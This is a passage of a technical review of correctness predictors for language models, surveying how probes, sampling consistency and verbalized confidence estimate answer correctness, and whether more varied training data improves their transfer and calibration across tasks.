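# Training-data diversity and transferable correctness predictors for language models

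## What a correctness predictor is and how its transfer is measured

A correctness predictor estimates how likely a language model is to answer a question correctly. It takes the question, often together with the model's answer, and outputs a probability between 0 and 1. Language models' wrong answers read as fluently as their right ones, so developers can use this probability to decide when to pass a question to a stronger model or a person, or have the system decline to answer.

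Correctness predictors are trained on graded answers. Each consists of a question, a model's answer, and a label that is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Most predictors learn from a few hundred to many thousands of these. Labeling is the expensive part, so anyone who has trained a predictor on trivia would like to use it on arithmetic or medicine without grading new answers. This reuse is called transfer, and it often fails. An obvious remedy is to train on more varied data. How much this helps depends on what varies and how the result is measured.

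### Before the answer and after it

The term "correctness predictor" covers two different kinds of prediction. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022), a study from Anthropic, named them P(IK) and P(True). P(IK), for "probability that I know", is predicted from the question alone, before the model has answered. P(True) is the probability that a model assigns to the word "True" when a prompt shows it a question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false.

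One of their prompts illustrates the difference between P(True) and P(IK). The question is who was the third president of the United States, and the prompt lists five attempts: James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson, George Washington. P(True) should be close to 0 for Monroe and close to 1 for Jefferson. P(IK) has a single value for the whole question, and its target is the share of sampled answers that are correct, here two in five, or 0.4. More samples give a finer target. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) uses 20 per question, which allows 21 possible values.

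A correctness predictor's target is the model's success rate, which is not quite the same as its knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of a model that is asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 and picks a number at random. It will be right about three times in four without knowing which numbers are composite.

A predictor trained to judge answers may instead learn to recognise familiar questions, because correct answers come mostly from questions the model knows and wrong ones from questions it does not. It then cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes this risk and avoids it by training on both right and wrong answers to questions the model can mostly answer.

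### Three sources of signal

Predictors draw on three main kinds of evidence, and the president question can go through each.

A probe reads the model's hidden states, the vectors that the model computes internally for each token. The researcher runs the model over the question, takes the vector h at the last token, and computes σ(w·h + b). The weights w and the offset b are learned from graded answers, and the function σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The result, say 0.55, estimates P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer. Taking the vector at the end of a proposed answer, such as "Thomas Jefferson", would instead give a judgement of that answer. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method. It averages the hidden states over questions the model got right, subtracts the average over questions it got wrong,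 and scores a new question by how far its hidden state lies along that difference.

Sampling consistency needs no training. It scores each answer by the share of attempts that give it, so Jefferson, which appears in two of the five attempts, gets 0.4, and the other three names get 0.2 each. This requires five generations instead of one, and a wrong answer that the model repeats in all five attempts gets 1.0.

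Verbalized confidence is what a model writes when asked how sure it is of its answer, for example "Thomas Jefferson, 70%". This method works with any model that accepts text, including commercial models whose hidden states are unavailable.

So the same question has produced 0.55, 0.4 and 0.7. Telling which is best takes many graded answers and a way to score the numbers.

### Ranking, calibration and the Brier score

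Here are six answers, three of them correct, with probabilities from three predictors. All the figures are invented.

| Answer | Correct? | Overconfident | Rescaled | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2 | yes | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 3 | no | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | yes | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 5 | no | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 6 | no | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| **AUROC** (higher is better) | | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
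| **ECE** (lower is better) | | 0.325 | 0 | 0 |
| **Brier score** (lower is better) | | 0.305 | 0.139 | 0.250 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random incorrect one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5 on average. Three correct and three incorrect answers make nine pairs. The overconfident predictor ranks eight of them correctly but scores answer 3, which is incorrect, above answer 4, which is correct, so its AUROC is 8/9.

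Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match the share of answers that are correct. If a predictor is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it scores around 0.7 are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins by probability, finds the gap between the average probability and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. With two bins split at 0.5, all six overconfident predictions fall in the upper bin. Their average is 0.825 and half the answers are correct, so the gap is 0.325.

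The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over answers. It takes in ranking and calibration together.

The rescaled predictor orders the answers the same way as the overconfident one, so it has the same AUROC, but its scores match how often the answers are right. Someone who accepts every answer scored 0.7 or higher would accept all six using the overconfident predictor, and half of them would be wrong. With the rescaled predictor, they would accept only answers 1 and 2, which are both right. The constant predictor has a perfect ECE even though it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) points out this weakness of ECE. The constant predictor's Brier score of 0.25 is still better than the overconfident predictor's.

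Papers compute ECE in different ways, so published values can be compared safely within one paper but only roughly, at best, across papers. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, others use ten bins of equal width, and Tian and colleagues describe the gap between confidence and accuracy as squared.

A predictor can also keep most of its ranking ability but lose calibration when it is applied to new questions. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) translated 3,000 mathematics problems from English into nine other languages and trained probes to predict, before the model answers, whether it will succeed. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a probe trained on English reached an average AUROC of 0.729 on the other nine languages, only slightly below the 0.758 reached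 by probes trained on each language. However, the English probe's ECE was 0.125, about four times the 0.031 of the probes trained on each language.

One likely reason is that 71.6% of the model's answers were correct in English, but only 14.5% were in Swahili. A probe trained on English will probably give scores that are too high in Swahili, even if it still ranks easier problems above harder ones. Paganelli and colleagues also tried to correct the English probe's scores with a single rescaling, fitted on labels from all ten languages. AUROC stayed at 0.729 because the rescaling doesn't change the ranking, and ECE fell only to 0.099 because the distortion differs between languages and a single curve cannot correct it.

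The calibration of untrained signals also varies between datasets. When Tian and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, its verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.068 on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and 0.389 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Agreement among ten samples had an ECE of 0.140 on TriviaQA and 0.451 on TruthfulQA, so ECE differed more between the datasets than between the two signals.

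### Tests of transfer

A dataset is one benchmark, such as TriviaQA. A task is a group of datasets that share a format or skill, such as short-answer questions. A domain is any source of questions with its own subject, format and difficulty, so a language can count as one.

*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests probes at three increasing distances from their training data. The shortest is in-domain, where a probe is trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest. The second is a new dataset of a familiar task, such as training on TriviaQA and testing on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The third is a new task, such as moving from short answers to multiple choice or yes/no verification. Across the paper's seven datasets, probes performed clearly worse outside their training domain, and the drop was largest between tasks. Raw hidden states and attention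 patterns, the features that did best in-domain, also lost much of their lead.

Test problems can leak into the training data even in an in-domain test. To prevent this, Paganelli and colleagues kept all ten translations of each problem on the same side of the split, so that the probe was not trained on a test problem in another language.

With several datasets, one can test transfer from each dataset to every other. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) does this for four benchmarks, which gives twelve directions, and freezes the predictor before testing it on a new benchmark. An average over all directions hides how much more similar some datasets are than others. MMLU-Pro is a harder revision of the exam benchmark MMLU, so the two are much closer to each other than to PopQA, which asks for facts about obscure people and things.

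Pairwise tests measure how well a predictor trained on one domain works on another. For a predictor trained on a mixture of domains, the natural check is the leave-one-out test, which involves training on all domains but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each domain. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) did this with 13 datasets in *CorrectGuard*, though their predictors judged the decisions of security filters, not answers to questions. They too found that ranking could remain useful where calibration had worsened. The test is easier when the left-out dataset resembles the training data. Two of the 13 datasets are named bipia and bipia_code, and a predictor trained on one has presumably seen something close to the other. Leaving out a whole task is a stricter test than leaving out a single dataset.

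A transfer score also needs a reference point. An AUROC of 0.65 on a new dataset may mean that transfer failed, or that no predictor would do much better there. To distinguish the two cases, researchers can train a second predictor on the new dataset and test both on the same questions.

### Learning the source in place of correctness

Training rewards a predictor for using any feature that separates right answers from wrong ones in its training data. Suppose a model answers 50 questions on sport and 50 on painting, and gets 40 right on sport and 15 on painting. A predictor that detects only the topic will have an AUROC of 0.75 on these questions, but 0.5 on arithmetic, where neither topic comes up. Format can also mislead a predictor. If long questions are harder in one dataset, length predicts failure there but may not in other datasets. One probe trained only on TruthfulQA collapsed on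 other datasets. When datasets are mixed, a predictor can also exploit their different correct-answer rates by recognizing which dataset a question comes from.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared their probes with text-only classifiers, which are given the wording of the question but nothing from inside the answering model. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the text-only classifier trained on TriviaQA beat the probe on other TriviaQA questions, with an AUROC of 0.852 to the probe's 0.804. On simple sums, the classifier dropped to 0.528, while the probe scored 0.858. So topic and wording alone can account for much of a predictor's in-domain success, but that success does not transfer.

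Probes can also transfer poorly. Those trained on narrower datasets (cities, birth years, Olympic medals) mostly learned directions at right angles to one another, which the researchers read as a sign that the probes relied on dataset-specific cues. The trivia probe scored only 0.50 to 0.60 across six models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems.

An easy check is to train a baseline on surface features and measure how much of the predictor's score it reproduces. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* uses word statistics and the lengths of the question and answer as the features.

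A probe can also transfer well by tracking the model's judgement of its own answer instead of the answer's correctness. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, asked four models whether their own answers were correct and examined the cases where the model's judgement was confident but mistaken. When a probe direction built from correctness labels alone was transferred between mathematics and film trivia, it tended to rank wrong answers that the model had judged correct above right answers that it had judged wrong, in all eight comparisons. Such a probe is still useful when the model's judgement is usually right, but it misses confident mistakes, which are arguably the ones most worth catching. Lu's cases are a selected subset, so they do not show how common the problem is in ordinary use.

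### What can vary

"More diverse training data" can mean several things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for another.

The simplest way to add training data is to use more examples from the same source, but the gains soon level off. Srey and colleagues found only modest gains beyond 128 to 256 graded answers for their stronger features. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that a probe trained on 2,560 trivia questions did as well as one trained on 48,540, and that the probe never did much better than chance on GSM8K, however many trivia questions they used.

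Adding datasets of the same task varies the subject and wording but keeps the answer format, while adding new tasks also varies the format and perhaps the kind of mistake the language model makes. In both cases, the usual method is to pool the graded answers from all the domains and train one predictor on them with an ordinary loss.

Training data can also be made more diverse while keeping the same questions. One way is to add signals, for example by giving a predictor both hidden states and sampling consistency. Another is to add answering models, so that the training data includes mistakes from several systems. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trains predictors on data from several models, both with and without access to the answer. *Pinocchio* (2026) tests a predictor trained on several models on thirteen others that were not in its training data.

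Adding a second dataset usually also adds more examples, so an improvement could come from either the greater variety or the larger amount of data. Paganelli and colleagues separated the two by keeping the training set at 2,100 prompts. Spreading those prompts over ten languages instead of using only English raised AUROC on the nine other languages from 0.729 to 0.741 and cut ECE from 0.125 to 0.043. Since the number of prompts was the same, the improvement came from the mix of languages. But the pooled training set included all nine test languages, so the result doesn't show whether the probe would also improve on a language absent from its training data.

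## The first mixed training set: Anthropic's 2022 experiment

Kadavath and colleagues mixed whole tasks four years before Paganelli and colleagues mixed languages. They trained one P(IK) predictor on trivia alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, missing-word passages and Python code. They tested both predictors on all four tasks and on school mathematics problems, which were in neither training set. They report in their abstract that P(IK) partly generalizes across tasks but is poorly calibrated on new ones. The data support both claims, but the size of each effect varies greatly by task.

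### From thirty answers to one probability

The team used four Anthropic language models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. All four were pretrained to continue text and had no further training as assistants. For each training question, a model wrote 30 answers at temperature 1, which allows answers to vary between attempts. If 20 answers were right and 10 wrong, the question went into the training set 30 times, with 20 copies labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know".

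Conflicting labels on the same question are a simple way to teach a fraction. If k of the 30 answers are correct and the predictor outputs p, the cross-entropy loss for that question is

−k ln p − (30 − k) ln(1 − p).

Setting the derivative to zero gives p = k/30, so the best output in the example is 2/3. The target is still only an estimate. If the model gets a question right half the time, the share of correct answers in 30 samples has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The team found they needed unusually large batches of 7,680 labels because the labels were so noisy.

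To output P(IK), the researchers added a "value head", a small extra output layer that turns the hidden state at a token into a single score. They trained it only on the last token of the question and read the prediction from the same token. They also fine-tuned the entire model along with the head, as later studies of graded answers also did. Unlike training a probe, fine-tuning can change the hidden states so that the prediction is easier to read from them.

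They had first tried training the model to answer "With what confidence could you answer this question?" in words, in steps from 0% to 100%. They hoped that a few solved examples in the prompt would then help on new tasks. Early experiments showed no major gains and they moved on, though they thought the idea worth returning to. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) put a similar question to newer models, without training them for it, before each of 1,140 Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked the tasks better than chance.

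### The five tasks

Two of the five tasks, TriviaQA and the mathematics word problems of GSM8K, have already come up. The other three are:

- LAMBADA, a set of story passages with a missing last word. In one, a man makes a phone call for Gloria, who is hard of hearing, and reads out her greeting: "this is ____".
- Mixed-Arithmetic, which has 19 kinds of computer-generated problem, from 4 plus 9 up to 622 × 363 − 596.
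- Python function synthesis, with 8,000 functions taken from public code on GitHub, 6,000 of them for training. The model sees the start of a file, ending in a function's name and description, and has to write a function that passes the project's own tests.

Neither training set included GSM8K. GSM8K also differs from the other datasets because the model writes out its reasoning before giving a final number, so P(IK) has to predict whether several steps of reasoning will lead to the correct answer.

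### Trivia alone against four tasks

For scoring, the researchers turned the fractions back into yes or no. A question counted as known if more than half of the 30 answers were correct. This affects the Brier scores, because even a perfect estimate of 2/3 is then 1/3 away from the label of 1 and adds 0.11 to the average. No predictor that reports true success rates could reach zero. The results for the 52-billion-parameter model were:

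| Task | In the mixture? | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | yes | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Mixed-Arithmetic | yes | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | yes | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | yes | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | no | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

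Adding three tasks did no harm on trivia. The scores there improved slightly, by little enough that it may be noise.

Transfer worked best on arithmetic. The trivia predictor had no arithmetic in its training data, but it still ranked a problem the model could solve above one it couldn't about 93% of the time. Its probabilities were much less useful, with a Brier score of 0.194, which is poor for a predictor that ranks questions so well. Most of the error was probably poor calibration, which training on the mixture corrected.

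The trivia predictor did poorly on LAMBADA by both measures. Its AUROC of 0.606 was not far above chance, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the constant predictor's 0.25. It gave low scores to nearly all the passages, whether or not the model could complete them. This may be because a passage full of unfamiliar names resembles an obscure trivia question, but that's a guess. The problem went away once the training data included LAMBADA passages.

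It helps to have both measures because they can disagree. The trivia predictor had a better Brier score on Python than on arithmetic (0.164 against 0.194), although it ranked Python questions far worse. Brier scores also depend on how many questions the model can answer, so they are safer to compare across a row of the table than down a column.

The paper's calibration curves show that the trivia predictor was mostly underconfident on new tasks. A system that relies on such a predictor will pass on questions it could have handled. *Confidence-Driven Multi-Scale Model Selection for Cost-Efficient Inference* (2026) gives an example in which a P(IK) classifier trained on MMLU chose between Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the classifier sent only 21 of 448 questions to the small model, which got 14 of them right. GPQA is much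 harder than MMLU, so the classifier was surely right to send some of the other questions to the larger model.

### Outside the mixture

GSM8K is the only row that tests the four-task predictor on a task it was not trained on. Its AUROC there was 0.752, against 0.624 for the trivia predictor. This improvement in ranking is the paper's best evidence that training on varied tasks helps on a new one.

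The Brier score also fell, from 0.200 to 0.121, but Kadavath and colleagues warn that this number is misleading. The model failed most GSM8K problems, so a predictor could get a good Brier score by assigning low probabilities to nearly all of them. If one problem in ten had counted as known, for example, a predictor that always output 0 would have had a Brier score of 0.10, better than either of the real predictors.

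The calibration curve shows that training on four tasks brought the predictions closer to the observed frequencies but changed the direction of the error. The trivia predictor had been mostly underconfident on GSM8K, while the four-task predictor was overconfident. Easy sums in the mixture may have led it to give high scores to anything with numbers in it. Someone using the predictor to decide which answers to accept would have gone from rejecting too many to accepting too many, which is worse for most uses.

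The researchers also tested whether P(IK) would change when the prompt included helpful information, although they had trained it only on questions without any. The largest model's P(IK) was 18% when it was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. Across TriviaQA, relevant articles raised the average P(IK), and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

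For GSM8K, the hints were worked solutions cut off at different points. P(IK) tended to rise with the length of the hint, more consistently with the four-task predictor than with the trivia one. The team also gave the four-task predictor two kinds of useless hint. Flawed solutions that led to a wrong answer produced lower scores than good hints did, but still misled the predictor to some extent. Solutions to a different problem lowered P(IK). Because only the hint changed in these tests, and not the question, the predictor can't have been relying on topic alone. This is arguably stronger evidence of a general signal than the GSM8K row of the table, though it concerns the direction in which scores move and is little evidence that the scores are right.

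### Model size

When the team trained predictors on trivia alone, AUROC on arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python generally rose with model size. Calibration usually improved with size too, both on TriviaQA and on the new tasks.

Increasing model size did not solve the calibration problem, however. The largest model had a Brier score of 0.431 on LAMBADA, which fell only when LAMBADA data was added to training. Comparisons between model sizes are also hard to interpret because each predictor forecasts its own model's answers. A larger model therefore has both a better-informed predictor and a different set of known and unknown questions. Small models get nearly all the questions in the harder tasks wrong, which leaves few known questions to rank.

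The researchers tested only the 52-billion-parameter model on GSM8K because the task was so hard. The evidence that mixed training helps on a task outside the mixture therefore comes from one model and one task, and the experiment does not show whether smaller models would have gained as much.

### What two training sets cannot separate

Three rows of the table compare the trivia predictor, which never saw the task, with a predictor that trained on it. The gains in those rows (0.059 on arithmetic, 0.247 on LAMBADA and 0.194 on Python) measure how much the trivia predictor lost when applied to a new task. They don't show that training on a variety of tasks helps, since a predictor trained only on LAMBADA might have done just as well on LAMBADA.

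More recent work has the same ambiguity. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on some kinds of lying failed on other true and false statements, and that a probe trained on every domain did well on all of them. Because every test domain was also in the training data, this shows that one linear probe can work for many domains, but not how well it would do on a new one.

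At least three things could explain the gain on GSM8K. The mixture contained arithmetic, which GSM8K problems require. It contained several formats, which may have made the predictor rely less on features of trivia questions. And it presumably contained more graded answers in total. The table covers only two of the 15 training sets that can be made from the four tasks. Training on trivia, LAMBADA and Python without arithmetic would have tested the first explanation, and holding the number of questions fixed would have tested the third.

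Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, addressed the shortage of tasks and part of the mixture problem. They gradually increased the number of training tasks to 14, covering 41 datasets, and separately varied the number of examples per dataset. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, compared training on one dataset with leave-one-out training on three, in eight models, always testing on a new dataset. Both studies evaluate answers supplied to the model, so their results may not carry over to predictions made before the answer, such as P(IK), for which data is harder to obtain in bulk.

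Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only five datasets of this kind. They also say that P(IK) may measure how hard a question is in general rather than what the particular model knows. They could address this only partly, with a small test of whether one model can predict another's knowledge.

The last limitation is the age and type of the models. The paper cautions that its methods may work less well on models fine-tuned with human feedback, as most current assistants are. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues point out that the 2022 models were proprietary and that Anthropic released no code, so outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly. Their own experiment closely resembles its trivia-only half, but uses linear probes instead of full fine-tuning. Their trivia-trained probes also transferred far better to simple sums than to GSM8K. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026)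 has since extended question-only probes to models that reason at length before answering, including OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b.

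## A probe trained on 41 datasets

The 2022 experiment trained on four tasks and tested on a fifth. Liu and colleagues trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 tasks and tested them on eight datasets from three other tasks. They borrowed the idea from instruction tuning, which trains a language model on many kinds of task so that it can handle new ones.

Their probes judge whether a supplied answer is correct, so they are closer to P(True) than to P(IK). The researchers wanted to know whether a language model has a "universal truthfulness hyperplane", a single flat boundary in the space of hidden states that separates correct answers from incorrect ones on any task. If it exists, a probe trained on enough tasks might find it and work on tasks outside its training data.

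### Starting from TruthfulQA alone

Liu and colleagues began with a single dataset, TruthfulQA, which several earlier studies had used to train truthfulness probes. Their main model was Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model from Meta. A probe trained on part of TruthfulQA correctly classified 82.28% of that dataset's test answers. On the eight test datasets, its average accuracy was 54.44%, compared with 50% for guessing. It did best on Story Cloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story (62.26%), and worst on CoPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event (46.50%).

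Fine-tuning the whole model on TruthfulQA gave similar results, with 79.50% on TruthfulQA and 56.51% elsewhere. Asking the model whether each answer was correct, with no training, gave 63.31% on the eight datasets, which was better than the TruthfulQA probe did on them.

The failure occurs in more than one model. Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA in eight models, and the probes' AUROCs on three other datasets ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

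### How the probes work

The team compared two kinds of linear probe. Both take a vector h from the last token of the answer, compute a score θ·h, and classify the answer as correct if the score is zero or higher. They differ in how they find θ.

Logistic regression chooses the θ that makes the training labels most probable. With yᵢ = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, it maximizes

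Σ [yᵢ ln σ(θ·hᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − σ(θ·hᵢ))].

This is the cross-entropy loss from the 2022 experiment with the sign reversed.

A mass-mean probe needs no optimization. It uses the same difference of averages as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' question-only probes:

θ = mean(h for correct answers) − mean(h for incorrect answers).

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and the averages are (1, 0.5) for correct answers and (−1, 0.5) for incorrect ones. Then θ is (2, 0), and a new answer with the vector (0.4, 3) scores 0.8, so the probe classifies it as correct. The second number has no effect because its average is the same in both groups. Logistic regression might still use the second number if it helped separate the training answers. This flexibility helps logistic regression on familiar data but also makes it more likely to fit quirks of the training datasets.

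The vector h comes from the model's attention heads, the components in each layer that gather information from earlier tokens. Llama 2 7B Chat has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads, and every head outputs 128 numbers per token. The researchers trained a preliminary probe on each head using the pooled training data, tested these probes on separate answers from each of the 41 datasets, and kept the best one or two heads per dataset. The final probe takes as input the outputs of all the selected heads joined together. With one head per dataset, this input comes from at most 41 heads and has at most 5,248 numbers.

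Keeping more heads per dataset slightly lowered accuracy. Probes on attention heads were at least three points more accurate than probes on the layers' overall outputs.

### Results on three new tasks

The 14 training tasks include sentiment analysis, topic classification, reading comprehension and deciding which noun a pronoun refers to. The three test tasks are short-answer questions (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SciQ), news summaries (XSum and CNN/Daily Mail) and sentence completion (Story Cloze, HellaSwag and CoPA). The table gives accuracy in percent. Each task's figure is a plain average over its datasets.

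| Test task | Logistic regression, TruthfulQA only | Logistic regression, 41 datasets | Mass-mean, 41 datasets | Asking the model | Full fine-tuning, 41 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 55.5 | 70.7 | 71.0 | 69.5 | 74.4 |
| News summaries | 55.2 | 72.3 | 73.6 | 66.5 | 82.2 |
| Sentence completion | 52.9 | 65.7 | 67.9 | 58.9 | 77.9 |
| All eight datasets | 54.44 | 69.24 | 70.47 | 64.76 | 77.67 |

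Training on 41 datasets instead of TruthfulQA alone raised the logistic-regression probe's accuracy by almost 15 points. It raised the mass-mean probe's accuracy by almost 20 points, from 50.71% to 70.47%. Accuracy improved in all three tasks, so a chance similarity between the training data and one task's test data cannot explain the gains.

The advantage over asking the model is smaller and varies more across tasks. For the mass-mean probe it averages 5.7 points, mostly from summaries and sentence completion. On short-answer questions, the test closest to how correctness predictors are usually used, the probe beat the model's own judgement by only 1.5 points, despite being trained on labels from 41 datasets.

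Accuracy counts only which side of the decision boundary an answer falls on, so it measures neither ranking nor calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration was the weaker of the two on new tasks, and these results cannot show whether training on 41 datasets would fix the calibration problem.

Full fine-tuning did best on average. Applying the original model's probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned model's hidden states raised accuracy from 69.24% to 75.16% for logistic regression and from 70.47% to 74.46% for mass-mean. Fine-tuning had apparently moved correct and incorrect answers further apart along directions the probes already used.

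Results on two other models were mixed. On Mistral 7B, a model without assistant training, the mass-mean probe reached 77.11%, compared with 59.10% for asking the model. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the probe reached 73.88%, compared with 72.65% for asking, and the logistic-regression probe did no better than asking. So the probe's advantage depends heavily on how well the model judges answers when asked. Liu and colleagues suggest that the shared boundary becomes clearer in more advanced models, but three models that differ in size, maker and training are too few to establish that.

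### How new were the new tasks?

The researchers ran two easier tests as well. In one, the training data also included the other datasets of the test task, so that a probe tested on TriviaQA had trained on Natural Questions and SciQ. In the other, it included training examples from the test dataset itself. These are the average accuracies in percent:

| Method | New task | Familiar task, new dataset | Familiar dataset |
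|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 77.67 | 76.11 | 85.19 |
| Logistic regression | 69.24 | 71.36 | 79.06 |
| Mass-mean | 70.47 | 69.50 | 71.64 |
| Asking the model, with examples | 64.76 | 66.08 | 68.66 |

Adding datasets from the test task made little difference. Logistic regression gained two points, while the mass-mean probe and fine-tuning each lost one or two. Srey and colleagues, who trained their probes on much less varied data, found that moving to a new task hurt performance more than moving to a new dataset.

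Varied training may have removed most of the drop in performance on new tasks. But the test tasks may also have closely resembled some of the 14 training tasks, and the list of datasets suggests that they did. One training task consists of TriviaQA and Natural Questions with the short answers rewritten as full sentences. A probe tested on TriviaQA has therefore already trained on trivia from the same source, even if no question appears in both training and testing. HotpotQA, another training dataset, uses the same question-and-answer layout as the short-answer test. The researchers took solved examples from HotpotQA for their untrained baselines on short answers because its format was so close.

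The count of 41 also somewhat overstates the variety. It seems to include the six topics of one collection of true and false statements (cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts) as six datasets, and the easy and hard halves of one science exam as two.

The result on short answers is still encouraging. Logistic regression trained on other tasks, without any short-answer data, averaged 70.7%, about four points below the 74.9% it reached with training data from all three test datasets. The gap in the overall average is larger, mostly because of summaries. On XSum, logistic regression's score rose from 65.64% to 90.20% once XSum was in the training data.

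### The effect of more tasks and more examples

Liu and colleagues gradually increased the number of training tasks to 14, testing on the same three tasks each time. Accuracy generally rose as they added tasks. Full fine-tuning did worse than the probes with a single training task, but much better than the probes with more tasks. Fine-tuning can fit the peculiarities of one task more closely than a linear probe can, so its accuracy probably depends more on how varied its training data is.

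Each new task added both examples and datasets, and a second experiment helps separate the two effects. The team kept all the datasets and varied the number of training examples from each. Training on ten examples per dataset worked about as well as training on 800.

Ten examples from each of the 41 datasets give 410 in total, while 800 from each give as many as 32,800. If this 80-fold increase hardly matters, the extra examples that came with each new task can't explain much of the rise. The probe trained on 410 examples also did far better than the TruthfulQA probe, which was trained on up to 800 examples from one source. This is strong evidence that the variety of the training data matters more than the amount, although TruthfulQA is an unusually poor source and another single dataset would probably have done better.

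The researchers labeled more than ten answers per dataset, though. They also used 100 validation answers from each dataset to choose attention heads, which adds about 4,100 labels, and they tuned the remaining settings on further answers from the training tasks. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025) objects that collecting so many datasets is expensive even when each supplies only a few examples. For a developer starting from scratch, finding and formatting the forty-first dataset may take more work than labeling ten answers from it.

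The curve ends at 14 tasks, and the researchers describe a general rise with no stopping point, so it doesn't show where the gains level off. They also describe only one order of adding tasks. Accuracy will still be climbing at the end if a task that resembles the test data is added late, whereas adding it early will make the curve look flat. Averaging over many random orders would remove this effect. A cleaner test of variety would also keep the total number of examples fixed, at 400 for instance, and spread them over one, five, ten and 41 datasets. Paganelli and colleagues did this for languages, with 2,100 prompts.

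The results on familiar datasets give a better idea of how much adding training tasks could help. The mass-mean probe reached only 71.64% even when it had trained on the test dataset, about one point above its score on new tasks. The method itself seems to reach its limit there, so more tasks could hardly improve it. Logistic regression and fine-tuning had larger gaps between familiar and new tasks, about ten and eight points, so more varied data might still help them even if the mass-mean probe has plateaued.

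### Where the wrong answers came from

To get incorrect answers, the researchers picked a wrong option at random for multiple-choice datasets and reversed the answer for yes/no questions. For most datasets that supply only a correct answer, they asked GPT-4 to write a false one. They never used the probes on Llama's own mistakes.

The instructions for TriviaQA included two examples of what GPT-4 should produce. One question asks for the missing word in the title of Wolf Mankowitz's 1953 novel "A Kid For Two...". The correct answer is "Farthings" and the sample false answer is "Kookaburras". The other example, which replaces croquet with curling, is more believable. A language model that didn't know the title would be more likely to guess "Pennies" than "Kookaburras", so a probe that can reject "Kookaburras" may still accept the mistakes the model actually makes. Lu's work on self-judgement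 points to the same weakness, since a model often judges its own wrong answers to be right.

Invented answers can also be recognizable by their style. In the summary datasets, the correct summaries come from the original data and the incorrect ones from GPT-4. When trained and tested on the same dataset, full fine-tuning reached 99.38% accuracy on CNN/Daily Mail but only 76.80% on TriviaQA. Some of that difference could be because summaries are easier to check, since the article is in the prompt. But when CNN/Daily Mail was added to the training data, fine-tuning's accuracy on XSum fell from 78.66% to 58.20%. The model seems to have learned how CNN/Daily Mail summaries are written rather than how to check facts.

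There is some evidence that a predictor can learn from another model's errors. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained probes to find made-up names and other details in long answers, using five models. Probes tested on text from a different model usually came within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC of probes tested on text from the same model. This makes it less worrying that the wrong answers came from GPT-4. But the errors in that study arose in ordinary generation, so it is still a concern that GPT-4 deliberately wrote wrong answers.

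Liu and colleagues also note that some questions are beyond the model's knowledge, so its hidden states may contain nothing that separates the right answer from the wrong one. Training on such questions adds noise, and testing on them lowers the highest score the probe can reach.

### 700 datasets, without the answers

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the model's own answers in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*. They had Llama 2 7B respond to prompts from more than 700 datasets in 15 tasks, including question answering, translation, summarization and dialogue. Their predictor is a small neural network with three linear layers. It takes the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model has answered, and predicts whether the response will be faithful or a hallucination.

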